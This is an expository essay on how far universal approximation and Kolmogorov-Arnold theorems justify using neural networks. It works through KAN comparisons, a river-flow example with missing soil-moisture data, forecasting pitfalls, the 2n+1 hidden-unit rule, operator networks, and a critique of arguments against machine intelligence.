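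Later reports disagree about whether KANs outperform ordinary networks. *Scientific Machine Learning with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (Faroughi, Mostajeran and colleagues, 2025) reviews the field and finds consistent improvements in accuracy and convergence, though it lists computing cost and theoretical guarantees among the open problems. *SW-KAN* (2026) cites gains on a range of equations from solid mechanics. But Ni and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison by Khemraj Shukla and co-authors in which spline KANs were less accurate and less efficient than ordinary networks on the problems tested. Versions with polynomials instead of splines did better or worse depending on the random starting point and the polynomial degree. Most likely, KANs suit some equations and not others, so a modeller would have to try both kinds of network.

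### How much credit the theorem deserves

If Kolmogorov's theorem justified the design, a KAN with the theorem's layout should do well. Liu and colleagues tested one on a function of four inputs, similar to the example above. The [4, 9, 1] KAN, with the formula's $2n+1$ nodes, did much worse than a [4, 2, 2, 1] KAN with less than a third as many functions, so an additional layer, which the theorem does not call for, helped more than the nine nodes.

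To find the source of the KANs' advantage, Yu and colleagues gave ordinary networks trainable splines as activation functions. These networks matched or beat the KANs on all eight formulas. On the general datasets where KANs had done well, whether the spline came before or after the weighted sum made little difference, as did whether every connection had its own spline. The benefit came mainly from the splines, which are not part of the theorem.

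Ni and colleagues went back to four of the original five targets, built accurate KANs from the known formulas, and converted them into ordinary networks with the cubed ReLU. The converted networks computed the same functions but had more weights. Ordinary networks can therefore represent these four targets, so their plateaus in 2024 may reflect the choice of activation function, the training or the limit on size.

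Kolmogorov's theorem was a good source of ideas for KANs, but it is a poor argument for using them. It applies to every continuous target, so it cannot explain why KANs do well on some and badly on others. Nor do their failures count against the theorem, since it does not guarantee smooth component functions or successful training. A better argument for using a KAN is that the particular target probably has a compact smooth formula. Even then, Mukherjee and Talukdar note that no one has yet rigorously compared KANs with ordinary networks on approximation rates and numbers of parameters.

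### Kolmogorov's proof as a guide to learning

Freedman (2024), in *The Proof of Kolmogorov-Arnold May Illuminate NN Learning*, agrees with the critics that the theorem's functions are too wild to train, but thinks the critics overlooked the proof. In the proof, the inner functions only arrange the inputs for the outer function, and Freedman wonders whether the early layers of ordinary networks do something similar.

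The arrangement has a recognisable pattern of slopes. Take the point $(0.27, 0.85)$ from the earlier example with five shifted grids, and suppose that the inner functions are flat outside the gaps. When the point moves slightly, three of the five inner sums stay constant, one changes only with $x$, with slope $a$, and one changes only with $y$, with slope $b$. Each pair of sums has a two-by-two table of slopes, whose determinant measures how much the pair stretches or squeezes small areas. Nine of the ten determinants are zero and the other is $ab$ or $-ab$. Freedman calls this "minor concentration" and proposed looking for it in trained networks and testing whether encouraging or discouraging it changes how well they learn.

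Freedman and Mulligan (2025), in *Spontaneous Kolmogorov-Arnold Geometry in Shallow MLPs*, ran the first experiment on ordinary networks with one hidden layer and three inputs. Training often produced an approximate version of the pattern, with many determinants near zero and a few very large ones. It appeared for targets of intermediate difficulty, such as exclusive-or and its variations. They also saw hints that penalising the pattern can prevent learning, but had not yet found a way to speed up learning by encouraging it.

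Vanherreweghe, Freedman and Adams (2025), in *Scale-Agnostic Kolmogorov-Arnold Geometry in Neural Networks*, found the same pattern in networks trained on handwritten digits, with 784 inputs and two hidden layers. Larger networks had a stronger pattern but about the same accuracy, 98 per cent. Freedman and Mulligan had found very strong concentration in networks trained on random or blank data, so the pattern is not a sign of successful learning. Vanherreweghe and colleagues describe their study as observational and leave open whether the pattern helps networks learn or merely accompanies learning. *A Class of Rényi-based Concentration Metrics for Kolmogorov-Arnold Geometry in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) has since proposed further ways to measure it.

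The digit networks are too small to follow Kolmogorov's construction closely. His proof needs more than half of the inner sums to be flat at every point, which takes at least 1,569 nodes for 784 inputs. The largest of these networks had 256 nodes in a layer.

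## What the theorems justify when a modeller cites them

Applied papers usually cite a universal approximation theorem in one sentence of the introduction, as a reason for choosing a neural network, and leave the reader to fill in the argument. Fischer, writing for geographers, spells out more of it than most. Networks need few assumptions, if any, about how the data arose, the unknown function is the average output for given inputs, and networks can approximate any continuous function. As premises and a conclusion, the argument is:

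1. Apart from noise, the system's output is a continuous function of the measured inputs.
2. Neural networks can approximate every continuous function.
3. Therefore a neural network is a suitable model of the system.

The theorems establish what networks can approximate, at least on a compact set, but no theorem about networks can establish a claim about the system being modelled, such as a river or an economy.

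### Rain without soil moisture

Suppose a hydrologist records only rainfall. Each centimetre of rain raises the flow by 10 cubic metres per second when the soil is wet and by 2 when it is dry. The soil is wet on half of all days, however much it rains, and the gauge reads 1 too high or 1 too low with equal chance. After 4 cm of rain, the flow rises by either 40 or 8, so it is not a function of rainfall.

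A single ReLU unit represents the average rise exactly as $6\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, where $x$ is the rainfall in cm. For 4 cm of rain the average is 24, but the true rise is either 8 or 40, depending on soil moisture. The mean-square error is therefore $16^2 + 1 = 257$, of which only 1 comes from gauge error. More units, more records or better training cannot reduce it. The hydrologist can remove 256 of it by buying a soil-moisture sensor, although a statistician might call all 257 noise.

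A modeller can test for this before training any network by taking pairs of days with 4 cm of rain each and halving the average squared difference between their flows. The result here is about 257, and no function of rainfall alone can have a lower mean-square error on such days.

If the climate becomes drier and the soil is wet on only a quarter of days, the average rise after 4 cm falls to $0.25 \times 40 + 0.75 \times 8 = 16$, but the network still predicts 24. Each prediction is still off by 16, so the mean-square error stays at 257 and can't be used to detect the change. But the errors no longer cancel out, and over a season the network overestimates the extra water by half.

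Adding soil moisture as a second input would also have prevented this, because soil of a given wetness still responds to rain in the same way in the drier climate. It would not help if someone built a dam upstream. The same rain on the same soil would then produce a different flow, and records from before the dam contain no information about the new relation.

Whether the output is a function of the inputs depends on which inputs the modeller chooses and on how long the relation lasts. Hydrologists often add the previous days' rainfall as an input, which partly makes up for the lack of a soil-moisture sensor.

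### A growing family and a single network

In *Artificial Neural Networks*, an introduction for economists, Kuan infers from universality that networks can approximate the average output without the problem of misspecification. A model is misspecified if no choice of its parameters gives the target exactly. Fischer concludes the opposite, that a network is "inherently misspecified" because it can only approximate the target.

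Kuan allows the number of hidden units to grow without limit, while Fischer considers a network with a fixed number. A modeller always fits the second kind of network to data.

Fischer also points out that, as a consequence, the best weights of a misspecified model depend on which inputs occur. For example, when a straight line is fitted to $x^2$, the line with the smallest mean-square error has a slope of 1 if the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, but a slope of 2 if they are spread evenly between 0 and 2. A hydrologist who uses a small network to estimate the effect of another centimetre of rain may therefore get an answer that depends on the mix of storms in the records.

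### What "suitable" could mean

A modeller who calls neural networks suitable for modelling a river could mean that nothing rules them out, that they are better than other models, or that the fitted network explains how the river works. The universal approximation theorem supports only the first claim, though that was still worth proving in 1989.

Twenty years earlier, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert had shown how little a perceptron without a hidden layer can do. The standard example is exclusive-or, where the output should be "yes" only when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Suppose a single threshold unit could compute it, switching on when $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b > 0$. It must be on for $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, so $w_1 + b$ and $w_2 + b$ are both positive, and so is their sum, $w_1 + w_2 + 2b$. It must be off for $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, so neither $b$ nor $w_1 + w_2 + b$ is positive. But these have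 the same sum, which is a contradiction. Two hidden threshold units are enough, since $\mathrm{step}(x_1 + x_2 - 0.5) - \mathrm{step}(x_1 + x_2 - 1.5)$ gives the right answer in all four cases.

Minsky and Papert left open whether hidden layers would help in general. The theorems of 1989 answered that question by showing that networks with a hidden layer can approximate any continuous function. Reed and Marks (1999) note in *Neural Smithing* that universality is common and does not make networks special, but that its absence "would be bad news" because networks would then be too weak for many problems.

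One hidden layer is not always enough when the target is discontinuous. Eduardo Sontag found control systems that a network with two hidden layers can stabilise but no network with one hidden layer can, whatever its size. The controller has to find an input that produces a required output, and that input may have to jump as the required output changes, even if the system is continuous.

The theorem gives no reason to prefer networks to other models, because polynomials and several other families are universal approximators too. Gallant and White (1988), in *There Exists a Neural Network That Does Not Make Avoidable Mistakes*, prove that a certain network can reproduce a Fourier series, a sum of sines and cosines, and therefore has all the approximation properties of Fourier series. A modeller who wants only those properties could use the Fourier series itself.

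Kuan argues that networks are preferable because they need fewer parameters than polynomials or splines when there are many inputs. But this argument relies on Barron's theorem and requires the target function to have a moderate Barron constant.

### Successes and flukes

Hornik and colleagues asked whether neural networks' successes in the 1980s reflected a real capability or were flukes due to selective reporting and a lucky choice of problems. They concluded that their theorem showed the successes "are not just flukes".

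This claims too much. The theorem does rule out one explanation, that networks can represent only a narrow class of functions and researchers happened to pick problems from it, but it has no bearing on selective reporting. Suppose 100 teams use networks to predict whether an exchange rate will rise or fall in each of 12 months, and the networks do no better than a coin toss. Each team has a probability of 79 in 4,096, or about 2 per cent, of making at least ten correct predictions, so about two teams will have an impressive result to publish. The theorem is true in this case too. A good record on new data does count against flukes, provided that researchers publish the test results whatever the outcome.

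The theorem also does not rule out that training succeeds only on a special class of problems, and the experiments with parity show that this is a real concern.

Hornik and colleagues also attributed failures in applications to inadequate learning, too few hidden units or the lack of a deterministic relation. The missing soil-moisture sensor is an example of the third cause. But even if the hydrologist has the sensor and a perfectly trained network, the network can fail after someone builds the dam. Rain and soil moisture still determine the flow, but in a different way than during training. One can call the relation non-deterministic only by treating the two periods as one.

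Other failures fit the list even less well. A storm may be larger than any in the records, so the network had no data from which to learn its effects. Or the network may have a small mean-square error but miss the one flood that matters, in which case the modeller chose the wrong measure of error. The list is complete only if "inadequate learning" includes missing data and badly chosen goals, which makes the term too broad to be much use as a diagnosis.

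A bad forecast cannot refute the theorem, which is a proved statement about functions. The danger is that the claim that networks suit a particular river also becomes impossible to refute. If the forecasts are poor, the hydrologist adds units, then trains for longer, then blames noise, without ever trying another kind of model. A supporter of polynomials could defend them in the same way by raising the degree.

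The claim becomes testable if each diagnosis has to pass a test of its own:

- If the network has too few units, larger ones should be able to fit the training records better.
- If training has stalled, new starting weights may give a lower error.
- If noise is to blame, days with nearly equal inputs should have very different flows, and no other model should predict new days much better from the same inputs.

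Process-based models like Xia's are therefore useful even to a hydrologist who prefers networks. If such a model were much more accurate on some river than a network with the same inputs, noise could not explain the network's failure.

### Seven hidden units for three inputs

Some modellers have taken the $2n+1$ units of Hecht-Nielsen's middle layer as a rule for ordinary networks with $n$ inputs.

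*CoCalc as a Learning Tool for Neural Network Simulation* (2018), a teaching paper, cites the theorem as proof that a network with $n$ inputs needs at least $2n+1$ hidden units, and builds a network with three inputs and seven logistic hidden units. It also confuses the theorem with another result associated with Kolmogorov and Arnold, about the stability of motion in systems such as planetary orbits. *EPI-KAN* (2026), which models COVID-19 with Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, also treats $2n+1$ as a requirement for a single hidden layer. In deeper networks, it gives the last hidden layer $2m+1$ nodes, where $m$ is the number of nodes in the layer before.

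The rule fails for standard units, for example when a network with seven ReLU units and three inputs between 0 and 1 has to approximate $\sin(10\pi x_1)$. As $x_1$ goes from 0 to 1 with the other inputs fixed, each unit adds at most one bend, so the network's output has at most eight straight pieces and changes sign at most eight times. The target alternates between 1 and −1 at ten points (0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95), which takes nine sign changes. So at one or more of these points, the network's output is zero or has the wrong sign, and its error is at least 1, which is the largest error of a model that always predicts zero.

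Ismailov proves more generally that, with two or more inputs and any continuous activation function, no fixed number of units in a single hidden layer is enough for every continuous target. Ismailov's networks with $2n+1$ units in a second hidden layer require the artificial activation function described earlier, so they do not help modellers who use logistic units.

A particular function of $n$ variables may need fewer than $2n+1$ hidden units. If the inputs are never negative, one ReLU unit represents $x_1 + x_2 + x_3$ exactly. A Kolmogorov–Arnold network can also compute $xy$ exactly with two hidden nodes instead of five.

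The rule also ignores the amount of data. For the 90 inputs of the thirty-day river model, it prescribes 181 hidden units. That network has 16,653 parameters, while ten years of daily readings provide about 3,650 records. *Exploding the myths* (Maier, Galelli and colleagues, 2023) reports that environmental modellers most often choose the number of units by trial and error, fitting networks of several sizes and keeping the best. Neither Kolmogorov's theorem nor the universal approximation theorems provide a better method.

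### Forecasting the economy

Halbert White, who helped prove the 1989 theorem, did much to bring networks into economics, and in 1994 he and Kuan published a review of them for econometricians. In his later introduction, Kuan calls universality the property that makes networks useful to econometricians, but he ends by warning that a simple network may not do better than a conventional model with a fixed formula, and that a large one is hard to fit and unsuitable for small data sets.

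In macroeconomics, that warning matters more than the theorem, because forty years of quarterly figures provide only 160 records. A network with nine inputs and five hidden units has 56 parameters, so there are fewer than three records per parameter. A linear model with the same inputs has ten parameters.

White did not treat the theorem as a substitute for testing. In *A Model Selection Approach to Real-Time Macroeconomic Forecasting*, Swanson and White compared networks with linear models on nine macroeconomic variables, judging the models by their errors on data not used to fit them and by whether they predicted the right direction of change. According to Kuan, they found that a network selected by a standard criterion that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters does not necessarily forecast well.

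A further problem arises in forecasts several steps ahead, where a typical model predicts next month's value from recent ones, then uses that prediction as an input for the month after. *Neural Networks for Time Series Forecasting* recounts that, in work Timo Teräsvirta published in 2005, such networks often produced explosive forecasts unless the researchers adjusted them by hand or filtered out the worst.

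A network that is accurate one step ahead can still behave like this. If the fitted function has a slope of 1.1 in some region and the forecast stays there, an error grows almost tenfold in 24 steps. A guarantee of small errors in the function's values does not limit its slope. A rising trend also carries the series beyond the range of the records, where the guarantee no longer applies. In Zhang and Qi's 2005 study of simulated series, networks did much better after the trend and seasonal pattern were removed from the data, even though a network can in principle approximate both.

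None of this implies that neural networks forecast poorly in general. *Advances in forecasting with artificial neural networks* notes that they have outperformed established benchmarks in many cases, but also that there is much scepticism about their reliability. Both the successes and the scepticism come from experience with forecasts, and universality is compatible with either.

### Right for the wrong reasons

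Maier and Dandy (2000), in *Neural networks for the prediction and forecasting of water resources variables*, set out the decisions a hydrologist has to make when building a network, including how to measure performance, divide the data, choose the inputs and architecture, and optimise the weights. The universal approximation theorem does not determine any of these choices. They also asked for ways to extract the knowledge in a trained network's weights, which is a different goal from accurate prediction.

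The difference matters even when a network performs well on data held back for testing. According to Maier and colleagues, many networks with similar test scores have captured very different relations between inputs and outputs, some of which contradict what hydrologists know about the system. They conclude that a network must give good answers "for the right reasons" before anyone can use it with confidence.

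The river with wet and dry soil shows how this can happen. Suppose the soil was dry on warm days and wet on cold ones throughout the records. One network predicts flow from rain and soil moisture, and the other from rain and temperature. Both are accurate on the training records, and both pass the final test because the held-back days follow the same pattern. Then 4 cm of rain falls on a warm day after a wet week. The network that uses soil moisture correctly predicts a rise of 40, while the one that uses temperature predicts 8.

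The theorem applies equally to both networks, since each approximates a continuous function of its inputs. To find the faulty one, the hydrologist has to examine what each has learned, for instance by lowering the temperature while keeping the rain constant. The faulty network then predicts five times the flow, which makes no physical sense if the soil is the same.

*Understanding the Mechanisms Modelled by Artificial Neural Networks* found that extracting rules from a hydrological network was a better guide to whether it was correct than the usual error scores. Maier and colleagues also suggest building physical constraints into the network or its training, which can rule out some wrong explanations from the start. These constraints shrink the family of functions available to the network, so it loses some of the universality that modellers cite in favour of networks.

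### When the equation is known

The argument from universality is stronger when the target is the solution of a known equation. Training a physics-informed neural network means adjusting its weights until its output nearly satisfies a differential equation, such as the one for heat flow in a metal bar. For many such equations, mathematicians have proved that a continuous solution exists. In those cases the argument's first premise is also a theorem, with no missing variables or noise.

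Even so, only the approximation error is under control. *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) divides the total error of these models into approximation, estimation and optimisation errors. Estimation error arises here because training checks the equation at only finitely many points, and the network may violate it between them.

A related use is to approximate an operator, which turns one function into another, such as a month of rainfall into a month of river flow. Tianping Chen and Hong Chen proved a universal approximation theorem for operators in 1995, and the DeepONet architecture of 2021 follows its formula:

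$$G(u)(y) \approx \sum_{k=1}^{p} b_k\big(u(x_1), \dots, u(x_m)\big)\,t_k(y).$$

Here $u$ is the input function, measured at the points $x_1$ to $x_m$, and $G(u)(y)$ is the value of the output function at $y$. One part of the network computes the numbers $b_k$ and another computes the functions $t_k$.

A simple river model has this form. Suppose each centimetre of rain adds 5 cubic metres per second to the flow on the same day, 3 on the next day and 1 on the day after that. With 2 cm of rain on Monday and 1 cm on Tuesday, the extra flow on Tuesday is $2 \times 3 + 1 \times 5 = 11$. The amounts of rain, 2 and 1, are the $b_k$, and Tuesday's responses per centimetre, 3 and 5, are the values of the $t_k$. A DeepONet can also learn responses that are not proportional to the rain.

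The operator theorem confirmed that a good approximation exists and also suggested a useful way to arrange the network. As with Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, modellers still have to test whether that arrangement works well on a particular problem.

### Does universality matter for machine intelligence?

The most ambitious version of the argument concerns artificial general intelligence, meaning machines that match human intelligence in every area. On this view, if intelligent behaviour is a function from inputs to outputs, then a large enough network can represent it. Landgrebe and Smith (2026) reject this argument in *Why machines will still not rule the world* and maintain that such machines are impossible.

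They object that the theorem guarantees only existence, that it covers fixed functions on compact domains while real environments keep changing, and that it assumes a stable relation between inputs and outputs. Others share their point about existence. Halverson (2026), in *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, warns physicists that the theorem has two "blind spots", the number of units and how to find their weights. Berzal describes the theorems as the mathematical justification for networks' power to model complex phenomena, but gives similar warnings.

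The objection about compact domains is weaker. A program that accepts at most 1,000 words or word fragments from a vocabulary of 50,000 has roughly $10^{4699}$ possible inputs, and every finite set is compact. Tables with one reply for each input therefore exist, and some contain excellent replies. But nobody could build one, so their existence is no evidence that intelligent machines are achievable. Up to this point, Landgrebe and Smith are right that universality cannot refute their thesis.

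Their own argument rests on non-ergodic processes, in which the average over time in a single history can differ from the average over many parallel histories. They borrow an example from the physicist Ole Peters, a gamble that multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal chance each round. The average wealth of many players grows by 5 per cent a round, because $(1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05$. But a typical player loses about 5 per cent a round, because one gain and one loss multiply wealth by $1.5 \times 0.6 = 0.9$ over two rounds. They argue that human behaviour and its environment are non-ergodic, so past data cannot represent the future.

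Yet Peters's gamble is easy to model. Each round multiplies wealth by 1.5 or 0.6, with the same probabilities every time, and a network could learn this from past rounds. It would then correctly predict that after 20 rounds the average wealth is 2.65 times the initial amount and the median is 0.35 times. Landgrebe and Smith anticipate this objection and argue that such a simple example does not carry over to complex systems. They may be right, but then non-ergodicity alone is not the obstacle. They would also have to show that no choice of variables gives a stable relation of the kind that soil moisture gave for the river in a drier climate.

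Their most serious error is to treat the theorems' limits as evidence for their thesis. They write that the universal approximation theorems and a principle of physics about simulating physical systems "both show that complex system behaviour is out of scope for mathematics". But a theorem leaves open the cases it does not cover. Kolmogorov proved the superposition theorem only for continuous functions, and Ismailov later proved that discontinuous functions have such a formula too. Likewise, the lack of a guarantee that a model will work in a changing environment does not prove that it will fail.

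Landgrebe and Smith also make the testable prediction that machines will not cope with sequences of text absent from their training material. Halverson recounts that in May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points, and that nine mathematicians verified the result. No training material contained that disproof, because nobody had found one before.
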